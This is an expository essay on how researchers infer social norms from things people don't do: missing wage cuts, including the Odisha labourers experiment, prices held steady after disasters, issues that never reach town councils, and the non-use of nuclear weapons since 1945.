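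In his work on markets, Roth often found distaste to be a constraint "every bit as real as the constraints imposed by technology". That fits the exclusion account, because an engineer rules out an impossible machine without weighing its price. But the constraint changes over time. Lending money at interest used to be widely considered repugnant and no longer is, while slavery and indentured servitude have become more repugnant.

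### Can a large enough cost do the same work?

Many economists would reply that we don't need exclusion at all, because we can describe any forbidden option as a very expensive one. Write v(a) for what an action a yields, and let K be the cost of breaking the norm. A clerk who excludes forbidden actions picks the highest v(a) among the permitted ones. A clerk who weighs everything picks the highest v(a) overall, after subtracting K from each forbidden action. The two clerks choose identically whenever

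K > v(best forbidden action) − v(best permitted action)

If calling an employer would bring in 150 euros and restricting the water brings in 90, any K above 60 euros keeps the call out of the log. The log would look the same whether K were 61 euros or 6 million, or the clerk had never weighed the call at all. A record of what people did can give us at most a lower limit for K, and only if we know what the forbidden action would have yielded.

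The same approach can explain the choice of Sen's guest. Suppose she values an apple at 5, and the embarrassment of taking the last one reduces that value by 8. The last apple is then worth −3 to her, so she would rather take nothing, while an apple from a basket of two is still worth 5. She can rank her options consistently if we treat "the last apple" and "an apple with another left over" as different outcomes. Sen accepted that people may care about how an outcome comes about as well as what they end up with.

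But if this repair lets us describe outcomes however we like, we can make any behaviour look consistent, and the theory no longer rules anything out. If a guest took apples only on Tuesdays, we could say that she values "an apple on a Tuesday". The philosopher John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple deprives someone else, so it counts as a different outcome from taking one of several, but taking an apple on a different day normally doesn't.

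The economist can also justify the description by using it to predict something new. If embarrassment explains the guest's choice, she should leave the last pear too, but eat the last apple when she is alone in the kitchen.

The two accounts do predict different behavior when a norm forbids every available option. A clerk who weighs the options can still choose the least bad one, but a clerk who never considers forbidden options has none left to choose from. In the story with two boys and one liver, Robert had to let a child die whatever he did. People thought better of him for deliberating, so even those who refuse to weigh a life against money seem to accept that someone may have to weigh one life against another.

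### What happens as the stakes rise?

A clerk who sees breaking the norm as a large loss should also behave differently from one who rules it out entirely if the stakes rise without limit. If the first clerk's loss is equivalent to 5,000 euros, she will call the employer once the call gains her more than that, whereas the second will not call for any sum.

An infinite K is not equivalent to Raz's exclusion, because the two differ once there is any risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a debtor's "home" number is really his work number. If K is 5,000 euros, the risk costs the clerk half a euro on average, so she will call if she expects to recover 40 euros. If K is infinite, the expected cost of calling is also infinite, so she can never call. Raz's exclusion can still allow the call, because a rule against choosing to call employers need not forbid every action that might reach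 one by accident.

An experiment can show that a clerk's refusal was not absolute, but it can't prove that it was, because no experiment can raise the stakes indefinitely. If she turns down 20,000 euros, she might still accept a larger sum. If she gives in, that doesn't prove she had been weighing the call all along. Exclusionary reasons can have limited scope, and her rule may have been to ignore money unless someone's life depended on it.

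The available evidence suggests that people often compromise on values they treat as absolute. The economics site Econlib, summarising Tetlock's work, reports that 90 per cent of those surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption rights. But Tetlock and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people softened their opposition to organ sales if he convinced them both that the sales would save people who would otherwise die and that the poor would get help buying organs and would not have to sell their own out of desperation. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports more generally that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

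These people were responding to the news that something else they cared about, such as saving lives, was also at stake, not to a larger sum of money. They were also giving opinions without having to pay for anything, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's actual choices may contradict the values they call sacred. Economists add that scarcity makes such trade-offs unavoidable. A hospital that refuses to put a price on life still has a budget, and an analyst can calculate a price by dividing the money it declined to spend by the number of patients that money would have saved. But this calculation does not show that anyone at the hospital thought in those terms.

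Offering the water company's clerks ever larger sums to call employers could therefore mislead an investigator about how firm the norm is. The clerks might refuse every offer but agree at once if they learnt that the unpaid bills were about to close a children's clinic. The investigator should vary the kind of reason for breaking the norm as well as the amount of money.

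## What do missing wage cuts and price rises show?

Employers seldom cut the wages of current employees, even in a recession, when sales are falling and others would do the job for less. Economists have studied the absence of wage cuts closely because it may help explain unemployment. If wages can't fall, firms may lay people off instead. Economists have used payroll records, interviews, surveys and a field experiment in which they controlled who could see a worker accept low pay.

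### How rare are pay cuts?

Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz (2021), in *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments*, used records from the largest American payroll company, which handled the pay of about one in eight US workers between 2008 and 2016. The records list each worker's *base wage* (an hourly rate or contracted salary) separately from bonuses and overtime. Among people who stayed with the same employer, only 2 per cent took a cut in their nominal base wage (the dollar amount before adjusting for inflation) in a given year, and about 35 per cent saw no change.

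Cuts look much more common in other data. Jardim, Solon and Vigdor (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, compared wages one year apart in Washington State payroll records, for 40 periods between 2005 and 2015. In every period, at least 20 per cent of workers who kept their jobs took a nominal cut. But the study measured earnings per hour, so a worker who lost a bonus or overtime could appear to have taken a wage cut even if her base wage stayed the same.

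| Measure of pay | Share of workers whose pay fell |
|---|---|
| Base wage, same employer (Grigsby and colleagues) | 2% |
| Base wage plus bonuses, same employer (Grigsby and colleagues) | 16% |
| Earnings per hour, same employer, Washington State (Jardim and colleagues) | at least 20% |
| Base wage, people who changed employer (Grigsby and colleagues) | 38% |

So the gap is narrower than "wages never fall". Employers avoid reducing the guaranteed pay of people they already employ.

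The payroll data also have a gap at small raises. Grigsby and colleagues found that many more workers get a raise of 2 to 4 per cent than one of 0.1 to 2 per cent. Employers may think a tiny raise is not worth the paperwork, or that it would insult workers. Paperwork could also explain why tiny cuts are missing, but it can't explain the lack of large ones.

Employers do cut base pay when things get bad enough. During the Great Recession, 6.6 per cent of salaried workers took a cut. In *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession*, Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues (2021) counted as many cuts within three months of 2020 as in the whole of the Great Recession, mostly among the best paid, though many employers soon reversed them. So American managers have clearly thought of cutting pay, and no law prevents all of them from doing it.

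Inflation lets employers reduce real pay without cutting the number on the payslip. Hurst, Patterson and colleagues (2026) report in *Sticky Wage Norms and the Real Wage Cost of Unexpected Inflation* that most US firms give the majority of their workers the same percentage raise each year, and that these standard raises changed little when inflation jumped. Among workers who stayed with one firm from 2021 to 2024, 43 per cent lost purchasing power, by about 9 per cent on average. The title calls the standard raises "norms", but a firm may repeat last year's figure out of habit, without anybody thinking it should.

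Payroll records list only wages that an employer offered and a worker accepted. If nobody works for less than a certain wage, workers may be turning down lower offers, or employers may never make them. To find out which, someone has to offer lower wages and see whether workers accept.

### Job offers indoors and in the street

Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Social Norms as a Determinant of Aggregate Labor Supply*, studied villages in Odisha, in eastern India, where farmers hire labourers by the day. Each village has a going rate for each task, which almost everyone knows. There are almost no unions, employers ignore the minimum wage, and 89 per cent of workers said they never met to discuss pay. In the quiet months, the labourers wanted work but had none on about 43 per cent of days, yet they hardly ever worked for less than the going rate.

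Some village labourers might be glad to work for less than the prevailing wage if their neighbours would not find out. An economist with only the village wage records might conclude that no one would accept less.

In each of 183 villages, the researchers recruited a farmer who regularly hired local labourers. He went to workers' homes, as farmers there normally do, and offered a day's work on his land. A research assistant then told the worker the wage. The researchers randomly chose whether a village's offers would be at the going rate or 10 per cent below it, and how many people would hear the wage:

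- **Public:** everyone stayed in the street, with about five onlookers, most of them other labourers.
- **Employer only:** the assistant and the farmer went inside with the worker, or to a private spot beside the house.
- **Private:** only the assistant went in, and promised not to tell the farmer the wage.

The assistant presented the conversation as a short survey, so neighbours had no reason to suspect it was about pay. The 502 men who received offers included no more than three from any village, and all the men in a village got the same kind of offer, which made word of a private pay cut less likely to spread. The researchers visited the fields to see who turned up, and they paid the men in envelopes. Afterwards they unexpectedly paid the missing 10 per cent, so that everyone could truthfully say he had earned the going rate.

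Breza and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in October 2025. The February 2024 revision of their working paper gives these rates of acceptance for men who regularly do farm work:

| Wage offered | Private | Employer only | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going rate | 33% | 36% | 37% |
| 10 per cent below | 26.4% | 18.8% | 1.8% |

Some accounts, including the summary that Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) published as *Scabs*, give 18 per cent as the share who accepted a wage cut in private. That figure includes men who don't usually work on farms. The 2024 revision reports results with and without these men. With them included, acceptance was 18.4 per cent in private and 4.8 per cent in public.

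### Why low value cannot explain the refusals

Privacy made a large difference to whether men accepted the reduced wage, so their refusals can't be explained only by a belief that a day's work is worth more. A man who believed that should refuse whether or not others knew his choice.

The offers at the going rate deal with another worry. A farmer who steps into someone's house to discuss a job might seem friendlier, or the job might seem more attractive for some other reason. If so, privacy should also have made men more willing to work at the going rate. It made no detectable difference. We can subtract any such general effect of privacy from its effect on pay cuts:

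(26.4 − 1.8) − (33 − 37) = 28.6 percentage points

Breza and colleagues, working from unrounded figures, put it at 28.4 points.

The design also rules out other explanations for a gap. The men could not have overlooked the option of working for less, because a farmer offered it to them in person. They also could not have worked for less without it being recorded, because the researchers checked the fields.

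Nearly three-quarters of the farm workers refused the pay cut even in private, but the lower pay can explain only a small share of these refusals. Two-thirds refused the going rate as well, because many had found other work or had other plans that day. Lowering the pay by a tenth reduced private acceptance by only about 7 percentage points. Some of that drop could also be due to men who follow the norm even in private, so the experiment gives a minimum for the norm's effect.

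Acceptance of pay cuts fell sharply when other labourers could hear, but with only the farmer listening it was not statistically distinguishable from acceptance in private. The farmer's presence should have mattered most if labourers refused cuts in public out of fear of employers, for example because they didn't want farmers to learn how little they would accept. Asked for the main reason someone would reject a pay cut, 45 per cent of 110 workers in other villages chose not wanting to go against the group, 30 per cent chose other people's anger, and 25 per cent said that the wage was too low to live on. None chose fear of lower offers in future.

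### What it costs to be seen

Men who were offered reduced pay in public were 16.1 percentage points less likely to do any paid farm work that day than men who were offered the same pay where their neighbours couldn't hear. They also earned 32.4 rupees less on average. That works out to about 200 rupees (32.4 ÷ 0.161), or roughly a day's wage, for each man who would otherwise have worked.

Labourers who turned down a day's work didn't make up the loss by working more on other days. Their earnings over the week were 49 per cent lower, although this estimate is imprecise. A more cautious calculation, which counts only the lost day, gives 26 per cent. Since labourers in these villages found paid work on only about nine days a month in the quiet season, a man who turned down one day lost roughly a tenth of his monthly wages.

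The experiment shows what the men turned down, which an ordinary wage record does not. Those who would have accepted in private but refused in public must have thought that avoiding trouble with their neighbours was worth more than a day's pay, minus the value of a free day to them.

The experiment could not show what that trouble was, because almost nobody took a visible pay cut. In surveys, 90 per cent of workers said others would be angry with a man who took one. More than half expected him to be passed over when a contractor asked a villager to gather a crew, and 17 per cent expected others to exclude him from social activities such as drinking.

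The researchers ran a game in 13 other villages to see whether workers would punish someone for accepting a low wage. Each player and an anonymous partner started with 100 rupees. For every rupee the player gave up, his partner lost five. Players took almost nothing from a partner who had accepted a job at the going rate, but about 40 per cent of them paid to punish one who had accepted 10 per cent less. The instructions gave the wage only as a sum in rupees and never mentioned a "going rate", so the players must have used their own idea of what was too low.

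Players punished men from distant villages about as often as men from their own, even though a pay cut far away could not affect their wages. This suggests many players think undercutting is wrong in itself. Fear of anger would be enough to stop the others from undercutting, so both motives can contribute to the absence of wage cuts from the records.

The norm may also benefit the workers it restrains. Breza and colleagues estimate, in a rough calculation they call speculative, that wages would be 7 per cent lower and employment 7 per cent higher without it. By the same calculation, workers as a group gain 64 per cent more from their jobs with the norm, and nearly all of the extra gain comes from the farmers.

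The same norm could leave traces in ordinary wage data. Across India, farm wages rise after unusually good rain but don't fall back when rain returns to normal, and farmers then hire fewer people. Wages are stickiest where most agricultural workers belong to the same caste, and workers there can presumably watch and punish each other more easily. Districts differ in many other ways, though, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the experiment.

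### Managers who expect a bad reaction

Managers normally set pay in large firms, so the missing wage cuts there are cuts that managers chose not to make. In the early 1990s, the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 people in the north-eastern United States, including managers, union officials and recruiters, to find out why managers weren't cutting pay during a recession. He reported the results in *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999).

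Managers mostly told him that a pay cut would damage morale. They expected resentful staff to work less well, and good people to leave as soon as the economy improved. Layoffs hurt morale too, but the people they hurt most no longer worked at the firm. Managers also thought that staff would accept a cut if it was clearly needed to save the firm.

Suppose a firm pays its staff 5 million dollars a year, and they produce 8 million dollars' worth of goods. A 5 per cent pay cut saves 250,000 dollars. If resentment then reduces output by 4 per cent, the firm loses 320,000 dollars, more than it saved. A manager could therefore decide against the cut without any moral objection to it.

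The pay cut has low value for the manager because her staff find it unacceptable. If they didn't mind, output would not fall and the firm would save 250,000 dollars. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether the workers' norm or the low value causes this gap.

An investigator who studied only managers could easily miss the norm against cutting pay. If she offered them secrecy from other managers, they would still refuse to cut pay, because their own staff would notice. If she raised the stakes, they would give in, as many did in 2008 and 2020. She might then conclude that they had been calculating all along, without realizing that they were calculating how angry other people would be.

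The Odisha farmers were in a similar position. Almost three-quarters of employers there said workers would be angry with a farmer who offered less than the going rate, and 86 per cent said workers might refuse to work for him when he needed them most, such as at harvest. The researchers had to pay farmers to take part.

Bewley relied on managers' expectations, and many had never cut pay, so they may have been wrong. They may also have preferred talking about morale to admitting that they hadn't considered a cut. For *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages* (2025), Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues surveyed Danish firms in 2021 and linked the answers to administrative records. Their results partly support Bewley's. Firms said that cutting pay hurts morale and leads to resignations, and some saw a crisis as a good time for layoffs, partly because workers then consider them fairer.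 But pay cuts were not especially rare, and 15 per cent of firms with falling revenue had made them.

The survey also found a reason that doesn't depend on a norm. In a later version, Bertheau and colleagues report that 73 per cent of firms that had laid people off thought a pay cut would not have saved the jobs. Many wanted to change who worked for them as well as spend less, and lower pay would not have changed their staff. So part of the gap would probably remain even if every worker accepted a pay cut willingly.

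### Which losses do people accept?

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler looked for the norm among the general public. They telephoned people in Toronto and Vancouver and asked whether various business decisions were fair.

One question described a company making a small profit in a town with high unemployment and no inflation. 62 per cent of people called a 7 per cent wage cut there unfair. Others heard that inflation was 12 per cent and the company had raised wages by 5 per cent. Workers lost nearly as much purchasing power, but only 22 per cent of people called the company's decision unfair. Similarly, 61 per cent objected when a company reduced wages by 10 per cent, while only 20 per cent objected when it cancelled a bonus of the same size.

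These answers match the payroll data fairly well. Employers avoid the losses people condemn but often impose ones people tolerate, such as smaller bonuses and raises below inflation. The match doesn't prove that public opinion causes the pattern, because people may have learnt to see their employers' usual behaviour as fair, or they may overlook inflation.

Another question described a photocopying shop that paid an assistant 9 dollars an hour when similar shops had begun to hire at 7. Most people (83 per cent) thought it unfair to cut her pay to 7 dollars, but 73 per cent thought it fair to pay her replacement 7 if she left. These answers suggest that employers could pay new staff less in a recession without seeming unfair, but Grigsby and colleagues found that the pay of people who moved to a new firm rose and fell over the business cycle much like that of similar people already there.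 One possible explanation, from Bewley's managers, is that newcomers soon discover what their colleagues earn and resent being paid less.

### Price cuts among neighbours

Sellers who meet every day can have a norm against undercutting much like the labourers'. Breza and colleagues surveyed motorcycle-taxi drivers, butchers and flatbread sellers in the Kenyan town of Busia, and casual labourers there and in Bangalore, with about 30 people in each group. Almost all thought it unacceptable to sell below the going price, and few said they would do it even on a slow day. Depending on the market, between 73 and 98 per cent expected other sellers to be angry with anyone who did. These answers are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the sellers would accept a lower price in secret.

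*Does the Invisible Hand Efficiently Guide Entry and Exit?*, by Banerjee, Fischer and colleagues, describes norms that discourage vegetable vendors in Kolkata from competing. In an experiment, the researchers paid some vendors to sell additional produce. Profits across the market rose by more than 60 per cent, not counting the payments. When the payments ended, most of the vendors who had received them stopped selling the extra produce.

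The vendors had been forgoing profit, so the option was valuable to the market as a whole. It might still have been a poor choice for an individual vendor if she expected her neighbours to retaliate. Once the vendors had seen the extra produce sell, a failure to think of the option could no longer explain why they avoided it.

### Snow shovels and empty shelves

Shops also avoid some price rises. In the best-known question in the Canadian survey, a hardware shop that had been selling snow shovels for 15 dollars raised the price to 20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82 per cent called this unfair.

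Many economists would defend the shop, because a higher price leaves some shovels for the people who need them most instead of letting them all go to whoever arrives first. But most of the public seems to judge prices by a different rule. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler proposed that people think customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit. By this rule, a shop may pass on a higher cost but may not take advantage of a shortage. When a grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and raised the price by the same amount, 79 per cent found it acceptable.

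The survey suggests why shops might not raise prices, though it doesn't show how they actually behave. About two-thirds of people said they would walk an extra five minutes to another chemist if the nearer one had raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. A shopkeeper who believed them might keep shovels at 15 dollars only to protect next month's sales. This would resemble Bewley's case, except that the shopkeeper would be worried about how customers, rather than staff, would react.

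Earthquakes were a harsher test than snowstorms. *Prices and Supply Disruptions during Natural Disasters* (2014), by Alberto Cavallo, Eduardo Cavallo and Roberto Rigobon, uses daily prices and product listings from supermarket websites before and after the earthquakes in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011. In Chile, the number of products on sale fell by 32 per cent, reaching its lowest point 61 days after the earthquake. In Japan, it fell by 17 per cent and reached its lowest point after 18 days. Prices stayed fairly stable for months, even for goods that kept selling out.

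The shortages make this record more informative than prices alone. When a product sells out, some customers would probably have paid more for the last few packets, so a price rise would have brought in extra money that week. If the shelves had stayed full, we could suppose that the supermarkets kept their prices because nobody would have paid more.

Fear of angry customers would explain why the supermarkets passed it up, and the researchers take that possibility seriously. So would managers' own belief that profiting from a disaster is wrong. But there are other explanations:

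- Supermarkets may set prices by adding a fixed margin to what they pay. If suppliers didn't charge more, the formula would give the same price as before.
- Staff had more urgent things to do than change prices. This is plausible for the first week but less so two months later.
- Managers may have feared the government. Many American states ban steep price rises in an emergency, and a chain may expect fines or bad publicity even where no such law exists.
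- The data may not include the places where prices rose. A street seller who tripled the price of water would not appear on a supermarket's website, and a product that had sold out had no current price to raise.

An investigator could separate some of these explanations by comparing shops with different customers. A supermarket depends on people who come back every week, while a motorway petrol station mostly serves people who won't return. If only the petrol station raised its prices, fear of losing customers would be the likely reason the supermarket didn't. If neither did, and no law stopped them, the managers themselves may have thought it wrong.

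## What do undiscussed issues and unused weapons show about governments?

A missing wage cut is easy to name because everyone knows what it means to lower a wage, but the missing item in a town council's minutes may be a whole subject that nobody ever raised.

In the 1950s and 1960s, American political scientists disagreed about who ran the country's towns. One camp asked residents who was powerful, or assumed that the rich were, and usually found a small business elite in charge. A rival camp, the *pluralists*, looked at who got their way in actual decisions. Robert Dahl, the best-known pluralist, studied party nominations, public education and urban redevelopment in New Haven, Connecticut. Pluralists mostly found shifting coalitions, with different people winning on different issues. But they could study only issues that had come up for a decision.

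### Grievances that never become issues

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that this method misses half of what power does, because people with power can keep an argument from starting as well as win it. *Nondecision-making* is the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A council makes a decision when it debates a smoke ordinance and votes it down, but if residents hate the smoke and nobody dares to propose an ordinance, that is a nondecision.

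They borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase *mobilization of bias* to describe what holds such grievances back. The phrase covers dominant values, accepted rules of the game, power relations between groups and the means of force, alone or in combination.

Their example comes from "Springdale", a small town that Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman studied. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. Nobody had ruled against them, and the town's records would contain no complaint or refusal.

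A record of constant agreement can be misleading for a similar reason. If a president sends Congress only the bills he expects it to pass, he will seem to always get his way, even though he has already given up the bills he expected it to reject. Carl Friedrich, another political scientist, called this the rule of anticipated reactions. It could also help explain why Chile's presidents left so many of their powers unused.

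Bachrach and Baratz expected readers to object that nobody can observe a nonevent. They agreed that a nondecision is invisible, but argued that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the forces that hold it back. In Springdale, Vidich and Bensman had found both by living in the town and talking to people.

### Why the critics were unconvinced

Merelman questioned in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) whether any evidence could count against this theory. If townspeople quarrel and the business leaders win, the leaders look powerful, but if nobody quarrels, a believer in hidden power can still say the leaders produced a "false consensus". In a letter to the same journal that year, the two men partly agreed, accepting that if everyone in a town held the same beliefs, nobody could tell whether the consensus was false or genuine.

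Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, thought that data on nondecisions were hard or impossible to gather, and that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who held power. When he began making this case, nobody, including the concept's inventors, had done field research explicitly on nondecisions. Their later book on Baltimore did not change his mind. The book advised against relying on direct questions, because people might be unaware of a nondecision or want to hide it. That worry is reasonable, but it leaves researchers with files that don't record nondecisions and witnesses they can't rely on.

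The Baltimore book also redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that a decision-maker would then make a nondecision every time he won. He found the label applied to conservative appointments to city boards, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration. A term that broad can't help anyone tell one cause of silence from another.

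New Haven shows how hard that is. Mayor Richard Lee set up a Citizens Action Commission, full of prominent businessmen, to advise on rebuilding the city. The commission never objected to his proposals. Dahl took this as one sign among many that business did not control the programme. Dahl's critics suggested that the businessmen might be so powerful that Lee proposed only what they would like.

Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, thought the mayor was using the commission. He pointed out that by 1966 New Haven had received about 790 dollars per resident in federal renewal grants on one measure, compared with an average of about 54 for all cities. A mayor who was afraid of offending people would hardly have attempted so much. But these figures don't rule out the critics' reading, because businessmen may have liked having their city centre rebuilt. To separate the two explanations, we would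 need to know whether Lee had dropped any plans that businessmen would have hated.

Powerful people may also keep quiet. In Seattle, Delbert Miller identified a group of influential businessmen, most of whom favoured a "right-to-work" law limiting union power. They were afraid to support it in public, and it failed. Anticipated reactions, which had silenced the schoolmen, can also prompt action. In Springdale, a residents' club could get the village board to act because board members feared that the club would run its own candidates against them.

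Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of nondecisions mixes those that somebody brings about by covert control with those that come from a more general mobilization of bias. This is the objection that matters most for anyone looking for norms, because a council's minutes will contain no proposal to regulate a factory whether its owner privately threatens every councillor or the whole town thinks it ungrateful to criticise its main employer.

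Bachrach and Baratz distinguished power from authority with the example of an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts. If he was afraid of the gun, the sentry exercised power. If he was a trained soldier who believed in obeying sentries, he would have halted for an unarmed one too, so the threat was irrelevant and the sentry had authority. A social norm can also work through fear or through agreement, and a useful way to tell which is to ask whether people would still comply without the threat.

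In *Comment*, Frey (1971) answered Wolfinger in the same issue of the journal. He had learned from both camps and thought their quarrel was getting in the way of research. He proposed studying a nonissue in two stages. First, the researcher uses theory and comparison with other places to work out where one would expect people to have tried to influence a decision. Then she looks for the mechanism that stopped them. Like counting the water company's 400 open cases, the first stage establishes that there was something to explain. The second stage is still hard, but the method makes it possible to test the claim that people were stopped. If similar towns are silent too, or if she finds no mechanism, she should drop it.

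### Two steel towns and their smoke

In a 1971 study, Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949 and Gary in 1962, so for thirteen years Gary's records lacked a measure that its neighbour had adopted.

Lukes (2021), in *Power*, summarises Crenson's explanation. A single company, US Steel, had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted. Gary's politicians and residents expected US Steel to resist, so for a long time they did not raise the subject, even though the company had barely done anything.

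An anti-pollution activist in Gary, Indiana, recalled that US Steel's executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, "and pat you on the head". He would have preferred a fight, because then "something might have been accomplished". Gary passed an air pollution ordinance largely because the state or federal government threatened to act, and Crenson argued that US Steel influenced even the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it.

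Two towns can differ in many ways, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party few specific favours to hand out. But where industry was thought to be powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge. Crenson thought this was because the party could use the issue to bargain with industry.

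This partly answers Wolfinger, because Crenson obtained data on a nonevent by comparing cities, which Wolfinger had mentioned in a footnote as a possible method. East Chicago, a steel town, regulated its smoke in 1949, so Gary's politicians can't have failed to act because nobody had thought of regulation yet. The data from 51 cities make it less likely that the contrast was due to chance.

Crenson is less convincing about why people in Gary kept quiet. They may have been afraid of US Steel, or they may have valued their jobs more than cleaner air. Lukes praises the study partly because hardly anyone would choose to be poisoned, but he adds the condition that pollution control would not mean unemployment, which is a lot to assume in a town with one big employer. Cities where industry has a reputation for power often depend on it for jobs, so the 51-city comparison doesn't easily separate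 fear of industry from a reasonable worry about work.

Crenson also did not show that Gary had a norm against complaining. To establish that, we would want to know whether residents thought worse of a neighbour who criticised the company. If people complained freely at home and kept quiet only in front of the company's managers, they were probably afraid of US Steel rather than of each other.

Lukes also suggests looking at what people do when power over them weakens. His example is the Czechs in 1968, when the communist government relaxed its control. If people who had seemed content suddenly make demands, their earlier silence was probably not agreement. He admits that this evidence is never conclusive. Weaker control also changes what people think they can achieve, so someone who had stayed quiet because complaining was pointless would start complaining too.

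### Nuclear weapons since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This gap is much better defined than Gary's, because we know the action and who could have taken it. Governments that own nuclear weapons have certainly thought of using them, and a nuclear attack would be hard to leave out of the record. These facts rule out most of the possible explanations for a gap, leaving low military value, fear of the consequences, a norm, and a lack of occasions.

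Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm is also needed to explain the non-use of nuclear weapons. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that governments hold back because the other side could retaliate, which she calls "either wrong or incomplete". Deterrence works better as an explanation for the United States and the Soviet Union once both were heavily armed than for American wars against countries without nuclear weapons. She allows that luck played a part too.

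Tannenwald defines a *taboo* as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition" on dangerous behaviour, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* She traces the nuclear taboo partly to grassroots antinuclear movements, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations, and partly to the eventual stalemate between the nuclear powers.

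A rival account explains the non-use of nuclear weapons without moral revulsion. Tannenwald herself described this rationalist view in 2005: nuclear weapons are so destructive, and defence against them so hopeless, that a convention against using them is obviously sensible. Powerful nuclear states might also keep up a tradition of non-use because it suits them. A leader could follow such a convention without thinking nuclear weapons any more immoral than other bombs, and would abandon it once it stopped being useful.

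The absence of nuclear attacks can't settle whether a taboo restrained leaders, because there have been few real occasions for one. Tannenwald's later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, examines four cases in which American leaders considered nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. They held back in the last three. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a president without a taboo would have had a one in five chance of using the bomb in each of those three wars. The chance of no nuclear attack in any of them would then be 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent, so the same absence could easily occur without a taboo.

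Records of what officials said to each other are more useful. Minutes of an American National Security Council meeting in March 1953, during the Korean War, record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They evidently didn't share the feeling, or at least wished that others didn't, but they treated it as a real obstacle, which suggests that it existed.

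Evidence from the Gulf War points the other way. General Colin Powell, then the most senior American military officer, recalls in his memoirs that he had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They concluded that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread out in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Powell showed the analysis to the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and then had it destroyed. His stated objection to using the weapons is their low military value, and without his memoirs we might not know that anyone had considered the option. His decision to destroy the study suggests that he didn't want people to find out about it, which would make more sense if there was also a taboo.

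These leaders considered using nuclear weapons, sometimes in detail, so the taboo did not stop them from thinking of the option. If it restrained them, it did so by making the option look worse.

### Would the public object?

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the strength of the nuclear taboo among ordinary Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. American commanders could destroy the laboratory with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers randomly varied how likely the conventional strike was to work, then asked participants which strike they preferred.

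| Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Prefer the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 19% |
| 90% | 70% | just under 40% |
| 90% | 45% | about half |

If people refused to consider nuclear weapons at all, the middle column should have made no difference. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using them, driven mostly by judgements of military usefulness. Many who opposed the nuclear strike worried about setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

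I think "weak" understates the result. In the last row, about half the participants preferred a strike that would probably fail to stop terrorists from building a nuclear bomb, even though they could have had one with twice the chance of success. That isn't an absolute prohibition, but it is a large sacrifice. The experiment can't show how much of their preference came from moral revulsion and how much from fear of the precedent.

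Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated Truman's 1945 choice in a hypothetical war. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. The researchers varied how many Iranian civilians the bomb would kill. In another version, the air attack on Mashhad was conventional.

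| Attack on Mashhad | Civilians killed | Prefer it to the ground war |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | about 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | about 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | about 67% |

About 59 per cent said they would approve of the nuclear attack if the president ordered it, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. So some people who preferred the ground war would still have supported a president who chose the bomb.

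Comparing the first and last rows is the best test of a specifically nuclear taboo, because the number of deaths is the same in both. Support was about 11 percentage points lower when the bomb was nuclear. Some people therefore cared about the type of weapon, but most cared more about whether to save American soldiers by killing Iranian civilians.

The stories may also have made the taboo look weaker than it would be in a real crisis. Participants had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and the prospect of saving lives also softened opposition to organ sales. Participants were told what each option would achieve, whereas a real president could not know that bombing Mashhad would end the war. They answered in private, so those who chose a nuclear strike might, like the labourers in Odisha, choose differently in front of their neighbours.

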